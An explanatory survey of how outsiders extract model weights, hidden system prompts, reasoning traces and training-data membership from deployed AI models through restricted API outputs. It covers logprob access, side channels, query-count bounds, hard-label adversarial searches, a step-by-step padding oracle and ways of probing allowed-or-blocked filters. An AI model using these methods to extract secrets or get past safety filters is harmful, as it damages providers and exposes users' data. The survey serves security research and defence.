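# Extracting information from deployed AI models through restricted outputs

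## What does a deployed model return, and what does it keep hidden?

Companies deploy an AI model by running it on their own servers and letting customers send it inputs through an API (application programming interface, a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another). Customers receive the model's reply, such as a class label, a few probabilities or a paragraph of text, but not the model's files. Security researchers measure how much an outsider can work out from these replies about things the provider meant to keep private, such as the model's internal numbers, its hidden instructions and other customers' text.

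A *query* is one request together with the reply it produces. An *oracle* is a system that answers questions the attacker chooses, however briefly, without revealing its internals. A *side channel* carries information in how a reply arrives (its timing, size or order) rather than in what it contains.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML that let customers upload data, train a predictive model in the cloud and query it. At the time, all four returned a class label plus high-precision *confidence values*, the probabilities that the model assigned to the classes. These values are enough to copy a logistic regression model, a simple and very common classifier. The model's confidence for an input x is p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where w is a list of d weights and β is a constant. The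 logarithm of p/(1 − p) equals w·x + β, so each query gives the attacker a linear equation in the unknown w and β. An attacker who sends d + 1 random inputs can, with high probability, solve for every parameter.

The team trained models in its own accounts to stand in for victims' models, then attacked them. Copying one logistic regression on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree on BigML took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes, and at BigML's minimum charge it cost between 40 cents and 20 dollars, depending on the subscription. Each copy agreed with its original on every tested input. The algebra does not work on decision trees, so the team used the confidence values to identify which path through the tree an input had taken.

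The obvious countermeasure is to return only labels, without confidence values. Tramèr and colleagues tested this and still built copies that matched the target on more than 99% of the input space. The copies were somewhat less exact than those built with confidence values, and some of the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Language models are harder to copy than the small neural networks that researchers learned to copy almost exactly after 2016. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why the earlier methods do not scale. A language model takes in discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot change the input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes. Production models are also orders of magnitude larger than the networks in earlier work, and their APIs return numbers at limited precision. What an attacker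 can still get depends on which stage of the computation the provider exposes.

### One query, step by step

When a customer sends a question, software cuts the text into *tokens*, which can be characters, pieces of words or whole words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The network processes this sequence and produces a list of numbers called the *hidden vector*, whose length is the *hidden dimension*. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, called a *logit*.

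Carlini and colleagues write the model as softmax(W · g(p)), where p is the prompt, g is the part of the model that computes the hidden vector, and W is the final matrix. The hidden vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. In LLaMA, Meta's family of openly released models, the vector has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens.

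Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For logits z₁ to zₗ, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₗ))

Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides by the total, which makes the scores add up to one. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels in the division. The probabilities therefore reveal the differences between logits but not their absolute level.

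The server then samples one token at random according to these probabilities. Before the softmax, it divides the logits by a setting called *temperature*, so a low value makes the most probable tokens even more likely to be drawn. The server appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again for the next one, until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. Many services stream the reply, sending pieces as the model generates them. A reasoning model uses the same loop to write a *reasoning trace*, intermediate text that precedes the visible answer.

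### Four levels of output

A toy example shows what the provider reveals at each stage. A mail service asks a model whether a message is spam. The model's vocabulary has only four tokens, "Yes", "No", "Maybe" and "Unsure", with logits of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 69.6%, 25.6%, 3.5% and 1.3%.

| Output level | What the customer receives | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
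| All logits | Yes 3.0, No 2.0, Maybe 0.0, Unsure −1.0 | Everything before the last layer's output |
| Top-2 log-probabilities | Yes −0.36, No −1.36 | How the remaining 4.7% divides between the other two tokens |
| Chosen token only | Yes | All scores |
| Hard label | "Blocked" | All scores, and the token behind the decision |

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model that exposed its full logits, so they use the top row as a teaching case. Providers have more often offered *top-K access*, which returns scores for the K most likely tokens as *log-probabilities* ("logprobs" in API documentation). The two log-probabilities in the table differ by exactly 1, as do the two logits, so top-K access preserves the gaps between the leading tokens' logits. Some APIs also accept a *logit bias*, a number the customer adds to chosen tokens' logits before the softmax, and researchers have used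 it to recover the scores that top-K access leaves out.

A customer with less than top-K access gets no probabilities. If the model returns only the chosen token, "Yes", the customer cannot tell from a single query whether its probability was 70% or 99%. Repeating the query recovers some of this information. Over a hundred queries at a temperature of 1, "Yes" would come up about 70 times and "No" about 26. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of "Yes" rises to 88%, so a customer who doesn't know the temperature can infer little from the counts.

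A *hard label* gives only the decision. If the first two logits were changed to 2.1 and 2.0, "Yes" would fall to 48% and "No" would rise to 44%. A filter that always takes the top-scoring token would still block the message, and the customer could not tell that the case was close. The hard label hides this *graded information*, which is how strongly a model leans towards an output.

Free text is hard to place on this ladder. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks by whether they use scores, hard labels or only a string of text, and treats the string as the poorest feedback. Labels come from a known, finite set, so an attacker can look for the *decision boundary*, the set of inputs at which the answer changes. A string of variable length has no such boundary. This ranking is debatable, because a paragraph can carry much more information than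 a label, and the attacker's difficulty is finding a way to score it.

### What OpenAI's API returns in late 2026

Two years earlier, APIs gave users more access. Carlini and colleagues found that Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 exposed either full log-probabilities or a logit bias. Both companies changed their APIs after the researchers disclosed their attack.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's two main text interfaces, still lists top-K access. A customer can request up to 20 log-probabilities at each token position and set logit biases between −100 and 100. If a generated token falls outside the top 20, the API returns the placeholder −9999 instead of its log-probability. The page includes a sample reply, labelled GPT-6 Sol, in which the first token "Hello" has a log-probability of −0.317 (73%) and the runner-up "Hi" has −1.319 (27%). The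 sample is timestamped December 2023, so it illustrates the format but is not evidence of how GPT-6 Sol behaves.

For the strongest models the option has gone. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, the company instructs customers to remove four parameters whenever a model's *reasoning effort* (the setting for how much it reasons before answering) is anything other than "none":

- `temperature`
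- `top_p`, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens
- `logprobs`
- `top_logprobs`

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer the "none" reasoning setting, so customers cannot get log-probabilities from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, and the four parameters remain available when reasoning is off. According to OpenAI's current reasoning guide, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept "none" either. If the GPT-6 rule also applies to them, they return no log-probabilities.

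OpenAI gives no reason for the rule in the GPT-6 guide, so calling it a security measure would be a guess. The list of parameters to remove does not include logit bias; OpenAI says only that parameter support can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. The limits have also changed between releases. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported getting some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, while other models in the GPT-5 series returned an error for the same kind of request.

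OpenAI withholds the reasoning trace too. Its API returns the number of reasoning tokens and, in some configurations, an encrypted block that the customer can send back with the next request but cannot read. According to an earlier edition of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, customers can also request a summary of the reasoning. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the summary is a few sentences about keeping the answer brief.

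### What a reply shows besides its content

With each reply, OpenAI reports how many tokens the prompt contained, how many the model generated, how many of those were reasoning, and how many prompt tokens came from a *prefix cache*, which stores computation for the start of a prompt so that the server can reuse it when a later prompt begins the same way. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model generates 1,186 tokens, of which 1,024 are hidden reasoning, more than six times as many as the rest. Customers need these counts because they pay for the hidden tokens. The counts also roughly indicate how much computation the model used on a question.

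Another field gives the reason generation stopped: a natural end, a length limit, a call to an outside tool or a content filter. A customer can also ask for moderation results, which include a numerical score for each category of harmful content. These scores come from a separate moderation model, so a request can return numerical information about that model even when the main model returns only text.

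Error messages also reveal information about a model. The one in the forum thread reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", so a customer learns that the named model is a reasoning model. Anyone who receives a streamed reply can also record when each piece arrives and how large it is.

### What may be secret, and from whom

Providers guard the weights, meaning the learned numbers inside the model, and often the architecture too. Carlini and colleagues quote OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which omits even the model's size, and note that providers usually justify such secrecy by citing competition and the fact that a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, it also named competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the reasoning traces. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s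 new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train on its reasoning work. Training one model on the outputs of another is called *distillation*. Developers can read the raw trace of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, but OpenAI says in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* that its hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

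The *system prompt* is a block of instructions that precedes the user's message. It often belongs to a business that wrote it for a product built on a rented model, and it can also contain private examples or documents.

Customers' conversations contain even more secrets. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that people give chatbots personal histories and sensitive details to get better advice.

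Training data can also leak, though how easily depends on the stage of training. Du and colleagues review *membership inference*, in which an attacker tests whether a particular text was in the training set. On the huge datasets used for initial training, these tests do no better than random guessing once researchers control for flaws in the early experiments, partly because the model is typically trained on each text only once. Pooling weak signals across a whole document works better. The tests also succeed much more often on data from *fine-tuning*, a later and smaller round of training that repeats the same examples several times. Separately, researchers recovered large amounts of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by querying it repeatedly with different opening words.

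Which of these secrets an attacker can reach depends on the attacker's access. The *paying user* chooses the inputs and reads the full replies. Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker who learns only what follows from the prompt and output, and they explicitly exclude timing. The paying user's targets are the weights, the system prompt, the reasoning trace and the training data, so a provider can respond by returning less.

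*Another customer on the same hardware* also sends queries, but to learn about other customers. If a provider lets customers share a prefix cache, the speed of one customer's reply can depend on what another has just sent. Sharing a machine can also expose the model. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Wei and colleagues in which an attacker on the same server recovered the sizes of all a model's hidden layers.

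The *observer on the network*, such as someone who runs the Wi-Fi or a router, doesn't need to send any queries. Encryption hides the text from this person but not the size and timing of the packets, and removing log-probabilities from the API doesn't change that. By default, OpenAI pads the pieces of a streamed reply with random characters to even out their sizes. Customers who trust the network between their application and OpenAI can turn the padding off to save bandwidth.

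## How many answers does it take to learn a secret?

Information theory measures uncertainty about a secret as *entropy*, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, and a secret with K equally likely values has log₂ K bits. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so its entropy is 13.3 bits. If some values are more likely than others, the entropy is lower. The general formula adds up p × log₂(1/p) over all the values, where p is each value's probability.

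*Mutual information* is the average amount by which an answer reduces the entropy of the secret. An answer with m possible values carries at most log₂ m bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2¹³ = 8,192 codes, fewer than the 10,000 possible, while fourteen can distinguish 16,384. An attacker who halves the remaining candidates with each question ("Is the code above 4,999?") therefore needs at most 14 answers.

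Text can carry far more information. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits and a 100-token reply at most about 1,660, enough for 125 four-digit codes. Real replies carry much less because some tokens are far more likely than others. The toy spam filter in the previous section chooses among four tokens, which allows up to two bits, but its probabilities give an entropy of only 1.1 bits. That entropy may also be unrelated to the secret, since a reply that the server draws purely at random can have high entropy without revealing anything to the attacker.

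### Unreliable answers

Suppose the answers about the four-digit code are right only 60% of the time. Each now carries

1 − [0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4)] ≈ 0.029 bits

Dividing 13.3 by 0.029 gives roughly 460 answers instead of 14. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) describes a search that needs close to this many answers, apart from some smaller terms. The search starts by giving all candidates equal weight and adjusts the weights as answers come in.

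Those smaller terms depend on how sure the attacker wants to be. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) works them out for questions that compare the secret with a chosen value. If each answer is wrong with probability p, carries I bits, and the attacker accepts a probability ε of ending up with the wrong secret, the average number of answers for large K is at least about

(1 − ε) × log₂ K / I + 2 × log₂(1/ε) / [(1 − 2p) × log₂((1 − p)/p)]

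The part before the plus sign is the number of answers needed to find the code, and the rest is the number needed to confirm it. If answers are right 60% of the time and we accept a 1% chance of getting the code wrong, the formula gives about 450 answers to find the code and 110 to confirm it. Each tenfold cut in that chance adds about 57 answers, so a one-in-a-million chance takes about 800 in all. As p falls towards zero, so does the number of answers needed for confirmation, because a reliable answer needs no checking.

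The same arithmetic applies when a model's replies shift only slightly. Suppose the model outputs "Yes" 68% of the time if the code is below the attacker's guess and 72% of the time if it is above. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) covers this case, and the main term in the number of answers needed is again the entropy of the secret divided by the information in one answer. Each answer here carries about 0.0014 bits, so the attacker needs nearly 10,000 answers.

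### Secrets that leak in parts

The choice of question can matter more than noise in the answers. A thief may need 10,000 tries to guess a four-digit code if the lock reveals only whether the whole code is right, but 40 are enough if it confirms each digit separately, even though both locks give reliable yes-or-no answers.

In cryptography, a famous example of the second lock is the *padding oracle*. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) described it for a widely used method of encryption that splits a message into blocks of fixed length. If the last block is too short, the sender pads it with one byte of value 1, or two bytes of value 2, and so on. The receiving server decrypts the message, checks its padding and often sends an error if the padding is invalid.

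To decrypt a block, the server applies the secret key and then combines the result, bit by bit, with the preceding encrypted block. An attacker who has intercepted a block can therefore change its decrypted text in a controlled way, without knowing the key, by putting a forged block in front of it. The attacker varies the last byte of the forged block until the server accepts the padding. The decrypted text then almost certainly ends in 1, and reversing the combination reveals what the key had produced for that byte. The attacker then makes the last byte decrypt to 2 and searches for the byte before it in the same way.

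A byte has 256 possible values, so guessing one takes at most about 256 tries, and 128 on average. Guessing a 16-byte block one byte at a time takes at most about 4,096 tries, and 2,048 on average. Guessing the whole block at once could take 2¹²⁸ tries, a number with 39 digits.

A yes-or-no question yields the most information when both answers are equally likely. The first guess at a byte has a 1-in-256 chance of being right, so the answer carries about 0.037 bits. A guess at the whole block is almost certain to be wrong, so a "no" carries practically no information. The padding oracle is still inefficient by this measure, since 128 ideal yes-or-no questions would be enough to learn 128 bits, but the attacker is limited to questions about what the server checks.

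Vaudenay also found that the server's response to an error could limit the attack. In TLS 1.0, a standard for secure internet connections, invalid padding ended the session, so an attacker had a 1-in-256 chance of learning the last byte before losing access. WTLS, a version for mobile phones, sent a warning and let the session continue.

### A minimum for every attacker

These examples count the answers that a particular method needs. *Fano's inequality* gives a minimum that applies to every method. As Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it, an attacker can have a small probability of error only if the answers reveal nearly as much information as there was uncertainty at the start. For K equally likely secrets, the inequality is

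probability of error ≥ 1 − (total information + 1) / log₂ K

N answers with at most I bits each provide at most N × I bits in total. Rearranging gives the minimum number of queries for an error of at most ε:

N ≥ [(1 − ε) × log₂ K − 1] / I

Attackers often choose each question based on earlier answers. In that case, I must be the most that one answer can reveal at any stage, because a guess becomes more informative as fewer candidates remain.

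For the four-digit code and a 1% error, the minimum is 13 reliable answers or 419 answers that are right 60% of the time. Because these are minimums, both are a little below what a real search needs. For a hidden prompt of 100 tokens, with every sequence of tokens equally likely, an attacker limited to yes-or-no answers would need at least 1,644. Actual prompts have a smaller minimum because ordinary language has much lower entropy. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025) suggests that a provider can also use the product N × I to treat a rate limit as a budget of bits.

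### What Kaneko and Baldwin measured

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, applied this way of counting to language models. They tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. Their attacks had three kinds of goal:

- extracting a hidden system prompt
- getting past a model's safety training
- recovering an article that the researchers had made a model "unlearn"

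For the prompts and articles, an attack counted as successful when the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the original. Each attack ended after 2,000 queries.

The researchers compared attackers who saw only the answer with attackers who also saw token scores, the visible reasoning, or both. They call the scores logits, but they refer to log-probabilities and token likelihoods when describing the method. Attacks took about a thousand queries with the answer alone, about a hundred with the scores added, and a few dozen with the full reasoning shown.

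Part of the saving from the scores probably comes from letting the attacker read token probabilities directly instead of estimating them. One of the attack methods compares the probabilities of particular tokens, and without scores it has to estimate them by sampling the model.

Kaneko and Baldwin also estimated how many bits each reply carried about whether the attack had succeeded. They trained a small neural network using three methods that tend to underestimate mutual information, and kept the highest estimate. They then plotted the number of queries against this estimate on logarithmic scales. If doubling the information halves the queries, the points fall on a line with a slope of −1. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the average slope for each model lay between −1.03 and −0.97. For attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of requests, and so did not use the information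 in the replies, it lay between −0.32 and 0.26.

The researchers also made the models' output less random, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 in one series of tests. The replies then carried less information and the attacks took more queries.

The slopes are very regular, but it isn't entirely clear which attacks they cover. Kaneko and Baldwin report averages over all three attack types for every model, yet their description of the set-up lists GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 only for the attacks on safety training. They also say that no adaptive slope differs significantly from −1, but their table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. That single result could easily be chance, given how many slopes they tested.

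### Where their formula fails

Kaneko and Baldwin's main theorem states that every attacker needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

queries to bring the error down to ε. A simple case contradicts it. Let the secret be the result of a fair coin toss, and let the model answer truthfully when the attacker asks for it. The answer carries one bit, and one query is enough to know the secret with certainty. The formula gives a minimum of 10 queries for an error of one in a thousand and 20 for one in a million.

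The mistake is in the last steps of the proof. Fano's inequality implies that N × I is at least the entropy of the secret minus the uncertainty that remains after the attack. Kaneko and Baldwin put the remaining uncertainty below log₂(1/ε) and conclude that N × I is at least log₂(1/ε). This bound implies only that N × I exceeds the entropy *minus* log₂(1/ε).

The same paper derives the Fano minimum given above, for secrets with K possible values. Kaneko and Baldwin then replace it with log₂(1/ε)/I, provided K is large enough that (1 − ε) × log₂ K − 1 is at least log₂(1/ε). The four-digit code meets this condition for errors down to about one in 5,000. Under the condition, the replacement is correct but weaker than the Fano minimum. For the 100-token prompt with yes-or-no answers and a 1% error, it gives a minimum of 7 queries, while Fano gives 1,644. The paper's summary omits the condition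 and applies the logarithmic formula to every kind of secret.

For a secret with only two values, this form of the Fano minimum is negative and therefore useless. A more exact version gives N ≥ (1 − h)/I, where h is the entropy of an event with probability ε. This bound is 0.92/I at a 1% error and never exceeds 1/I, however small the error.

The number of queries does grow with log(1/ε) when every answer may be wrong and each repetition gives an independent answer. Suppose the attacker wants to learn the coin toss from answers that are right 60% of the time, and keeps asking until one side is 12 answers ahead. This takes 59 answers on average and gives the wrong result less than 1% of the time. Each further tenfold cut in the error takes about 28 more answers. If the server stores its first reply and returns it every time, the error stays at 40%.

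Kaneko and Baldwin use a stopping rule of this type, the *sequential probability ratio test*, to argue that an attacker can reach their minimum. In the coin example, the test needs far fewer answers than their minimum, which is 229 at a 1% error. Its speed depends on how strongly each answer favours the true hypothesis over the false one, on average. Here that is 0.117 bits, four times the mutual information, although Kaneko and Baldwin state that the two differ by a factor of at most two.

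The researchers' measurements don't depend on the theorem, but they don't confirm it, because a slope of −1 fits any formula that divides by I, including Fano's. To test the logarithm, they would have had to count queries at several values of ε, and they never state which value they used. They do report that no adaptive attack needed fewer queries than their formula's minimum, but that supposed minimum depends on ε and doubles when the error falls from 10% to 1%.

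Kaneko and Baldwin left the theorem and its proof unchanged in the version they published at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, except that they moved an assumption about the independence of the answers to a later passage. Their university, MBZUAI, repeated the formula in its November 2025 article, and the paper's abstract on the conference website still contained it in June 2026.

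## How can yes-or-no answers guide a search?

A hard label shows which side of the decision boundary an input is on, but not how close it is to the boundary. An attacker who can vary the input gradually can measure that distance with further queries, which gives them graded information even though the model never returns a score. A filter that answers only "allowed" or "blocked" also returns hard labels, so it can be probed in the same way.

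### Measuring a distance with labels

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, x and y, and returns only the sign of 3x + 4y − 10. The attacker knows that the rule has this form but doesn't know the 3, the 4 or the 10. At x = 0 and y = 0, the answer is "minus". At x = 8 and y = 0, it is "plus", so the boundary crosses the x axis between these two points.

*Bisection* halves the remaining range with each query. If the range starts as 0 to 8, the first query is at x = 4, where the answer is "plus", which leaves 0 to 4. The answers at 2 and then 3 are both "minus", which leaves 2 to 4 and then 3 to 4. After ten queries the range is 8/2¹⁰ wide, or about 0.008, and contains the true crossing point, 10/3 (about 3.33). About ten more queries along the y axis find the crossing point at y = 2.5.

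A larger weight makes the total reach 10 sooner, so each weight is proportional to the reciprocal of its distance. The reciprocals are 0.30 and 0.40, so the weights are in the ratio 3:4. The attacker can't learn the weights' scale from the labels, because 6x + 8y − 20 would produce the same labels everywhere. Confidence values would also reveal the scale, which is why Tramèr and colleagues could solve for every parameter of a logistic regression.

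With bisection, each further decimal digit of precision takes only three or four more queries. But a single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half, and later queries can't correct it. An attacker who gets unreliable labels therefore has to repeat queries or use a noisy search like those in the previous section.

### Estimating a direction

The shortest path from the origin to the boundary meets it at a right angle, at x = 1.2 and y = 1.6, and has a length of 2. This is easy to work out with two inputs, but a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072, and a neural network's boundary is rarely a single flat surface. Attackers therefore estimate the direction at right angles to the boundary near a single point on it. This is the direction of the *gradient*, in which the model's hidden score rises fastest.

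Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to do this with labels alone. From a point on the boundary, the attacker takes B tiny steps in random directions u₁ to u_B. Each step gets a label φ, which is +1 if the step ends on the side the attacker wants to reach and −1 if it doesn't. The estimate is the average

(φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B u_B) / B

Up close, the boundary is flat. A step labelled +1 points at least slightly towards the desired side. Multiplying by −1 reverses the steps labelled −1, which point away from that side, so every term in the sum points at least slightly the right way. The sideways parts are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so they tend to cancel.

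In the example, an attacker at the point (3.33, 0) might step right, left, up and down, and receive the labels plus, minus, plus and minus. The attacker then reverses the two "minus" steps and averages all four, which gives a direction at 45° to the x axis. The true direction, 3 across and 4 up, is at about 53°, so the estimate from four queries is off by about 8°.

Images need many more directions. On a flat boundary with a large number of inputs d, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the truth is roughly 1/√(1 + πd/(2B)), where B is the number of directions. For 3,072 inputs and 100 directions, the angle is about 82°, only slightly better than a right angle. Reducing the angle to 45° takes about 4,800 directions. A search can still make progress with a poor estimate, because even a slightly correct step brings it closer and the attacker can estimate again from the new point.

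Wrong labels harm averaging less than they harm bisection. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, the attacker needs about 1.6 times as many directions to reach the same accuracy, and if 40% are wrong, the attacker needs 25 times as many.

The step length is a compromise. Chen and colleagues proved that, apart from random error, the average approaches the gradient's direction as the steps shrink towards zero. With long steps, the boundary's curvature skews the average. But bisection never lands exactly on the boundary, so if the steps are too short, nearly all of them get the same label and provide little information. The researchers also subtract the average label from each label, which reduces the random error when the labels split unevenly.

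### How the searches became cheaper

Researchers developed these methods to find *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them. The size of the change is the distance to the boundary, so the methods search for the direction in which the boundary is closest.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* and described it as the first effective search of this type for complex models and natural images. It starts with an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves along the boundary between wrong and correct labels towards the original picture. At each step it tries a random sideways move and then a small move towards the original, and it keeps a move only if the model still gives a wrong label. The search adjusts the length of the sideways moves so that about half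 of them succeed. The researchers chose this rate because it suggests that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. It is also the rate at which a yes-or-no answer carries the most information.

The Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those from methods with full access to the network. It needed about 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, while a leading method with full access needed 16,000 runs of the network and as many gradient calculations. The Boundary Attack needed far fewer queries if the change only had to be too small to notice.

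Brendel and colleagues also tried two commercial models from Clarifai, one that identifies brands and one that identifies celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the researchers gave their search only the top name. The search still found misclassified versions of the images they tried, although most needed larger changes than images for research models did.

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, turned the problem into one about distances by defining g(θ) as the distance from the original image to the boundary along a direction θ. Unlike the label, which jumps from one value to another, g usually changes smoothly as θ turns. The attacker can measure g by bisection, turn θ slightly in a random direction, measure g again and use the difference to decide which way to turn. The researchers averaged 20 such comparisons for each update.

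On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the new method reduced the average change to 4.7 on the paper's scale with about 127,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 6.0 with 123,000. In tests on small images where the model had to give one particular wrong label, however, the two methods were about equal for the first 60,000 queries, and the new one ended with slightly larger changes. The new method also worked on decision trees, which have no gradient, with around 30,000 queries.

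Cheng and colleagues use several queries for each random direction to get a precise number. HopSkipJump, the search that Chen and colleagues built on their gradient estimate, uses one query per direction and gets one bit. Each round bisects to find the boundary, estimates the gradient, moves along it and bisects back towards the original image. The first round uses 100 random directions, and later rounds use more.

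Chen and colleagues compared the three methods at fixed numbers of queries. The figures below are median distances from the original image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Any wrong label counts as success. CIFAR-10 consists of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes.

| Images | Method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
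| CIFAR-10 | Cheng and colleagues | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet | Cheng and colleagues | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

A distance of 0.56 on CIFAR-10 is about 1% of the brightness range for each of the 3,072 values. HopSkipJump reached that distance in 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's distance was still much larger after 5,000. Of the two older methods, Cheng and colleagues' does better at 1,000 and 5,000 queries, but the Boundary Attack does better at 20,000.

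Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 20,000 queries would take about 11 minutes. Chen and colleagues noted that a service could also look for bursts of similar queries as a defence.

Later methods save queries mainly by avoiding exact measurements. An attacker can check whether a new direction is better than the current one by querying the new direction at the current distance. If the label has flipped there, the boundary is closer in the new direction. *Sign-OPT* (2019) uses this kind of one-query test to improve on Cheng and colleagues' method. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions at an approximate boundary distance instead of bisecting along each. It uses the median of the expected distribution of boundary distances, where a query has a good chance of distinguishing them.

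Prior knowledge also helps. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) guided the search with a model they had trained beforehand. With budgets of only 100 or 250 queries, they report a success rate about five times that of the methods they compared it with. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) presents a faster version of the search over directions and a theoretical explanation of the speedup.

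### Text replies and text inputs

The searches above work only if small changes to the input reach the model and the attacker can score the reply. In 2026, Sun and colleagues tested both conditions on DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads an image of a page and returns text. They made random changes to the whole image, scored each reply by its similarity to the original transcription, and used the differences in score to estimate a gradient.

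The pilot produced some severe errors on demonstration pages, including repeated and truncated text. But none of the nine pages that the researchers completed in the formal test met their criterion for success, a similarity of at most 0.05. They also failed to make the model produce text of their choice. The attack is difficult partly because the system rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels and compresses the image before the model reads it. This can erase very small changes to the image, so the attacker has to make larger ones and accept a less accurate gradient.

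Text has no point halfway between two words, so *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a sentence's *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method adds random noise to the embedding, converts the noisy versions back into new sentences and sends these to the classifier. If at least a set share of them, such as 70%, keep the original label, the method increases the noise, and otherwise reduces it. This binary search finds the largest amount of noise at which the label still holds, a rough counterpart to distance from the boundary.

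They intended these measurements for auditing, so that someone who finds an undocumented classifier can work out what its labels mean. Across several classifiers, including ones for emotion and spam, an average of 92.24% of the sentences generated for a label received that label. The distances are less exact than in the two-number example because they depend on both the classifier and the model that converts embeddings into sentences.

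### Was this example in the training data?

Classifiers tend to be more confident about examples they trained on than about new ones. An attacker who can see confidence scores can therefore guess that high-confidence examples were in the training set, an attack called membership inference. If the provider removes the scores, the attacker can use each example's distance from the decision boundary instead.

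In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), the researchers guess that the model trained on an example if the example lies further from the boundary than some threshold τ. To measure the distance, they start from a misclassified point and use HopSkipJump to approach the example as closely as possible. This takes so many queries that they ran the test in only some of their experiments.

In the same month, *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) reported that training examples lie further from the boundary than other examples. Its label-only attacks outperformed some earlier attacks that used confidence scores. Adding noise to the scores did not stop the label-only attacks, because they don't use the scores. Heavy regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely, reduced the leak.

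*Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) argues that researchers had overestimated these attacks' performance by testing them on equal numbers of members and non-members. Some examples lie far from the boundary whether or not the model trained on them, because they are easy to classify, while some training examples lie close to it. The paper proposes a relative measure of distance to deal with this overlap.

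The share of members among the candidates strongly affects how many of those an attack flags are really members. Suppose an attack flags 70% of members and 30% of non-members. If half of the candidates are members, 70% of those flagged are members, but if only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the figure falls to about 2%. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a one-shot alternative, notes that earlier label-only attacks need many queries and have difficulty finding many members while keeping false positives rare.

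### Recovering a network's weights

In the two-number example, labels revealed the weights of a rule with a straight boundary. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) extended this to *ReLU networks*, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. As long as no neuron switches between these two states, the network is a linear formula and its boundary is flat. When a neuron switches, the formula changes and the boundary usually bends, so each bend reveals something about one neuron.

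The method recovers one layer at a time:

1. The attacker bisects to a point on the boundary and follows the flat surface until it bends.
2. On each side of the bend, the attacker measures how the surface tilts by taking a small step along one input and bisecting along another to get back to the boundary. For 3x + 4y − 10, a step of −1 in x requires a step of 0.75 in y, which again gives the ratio 3:4.
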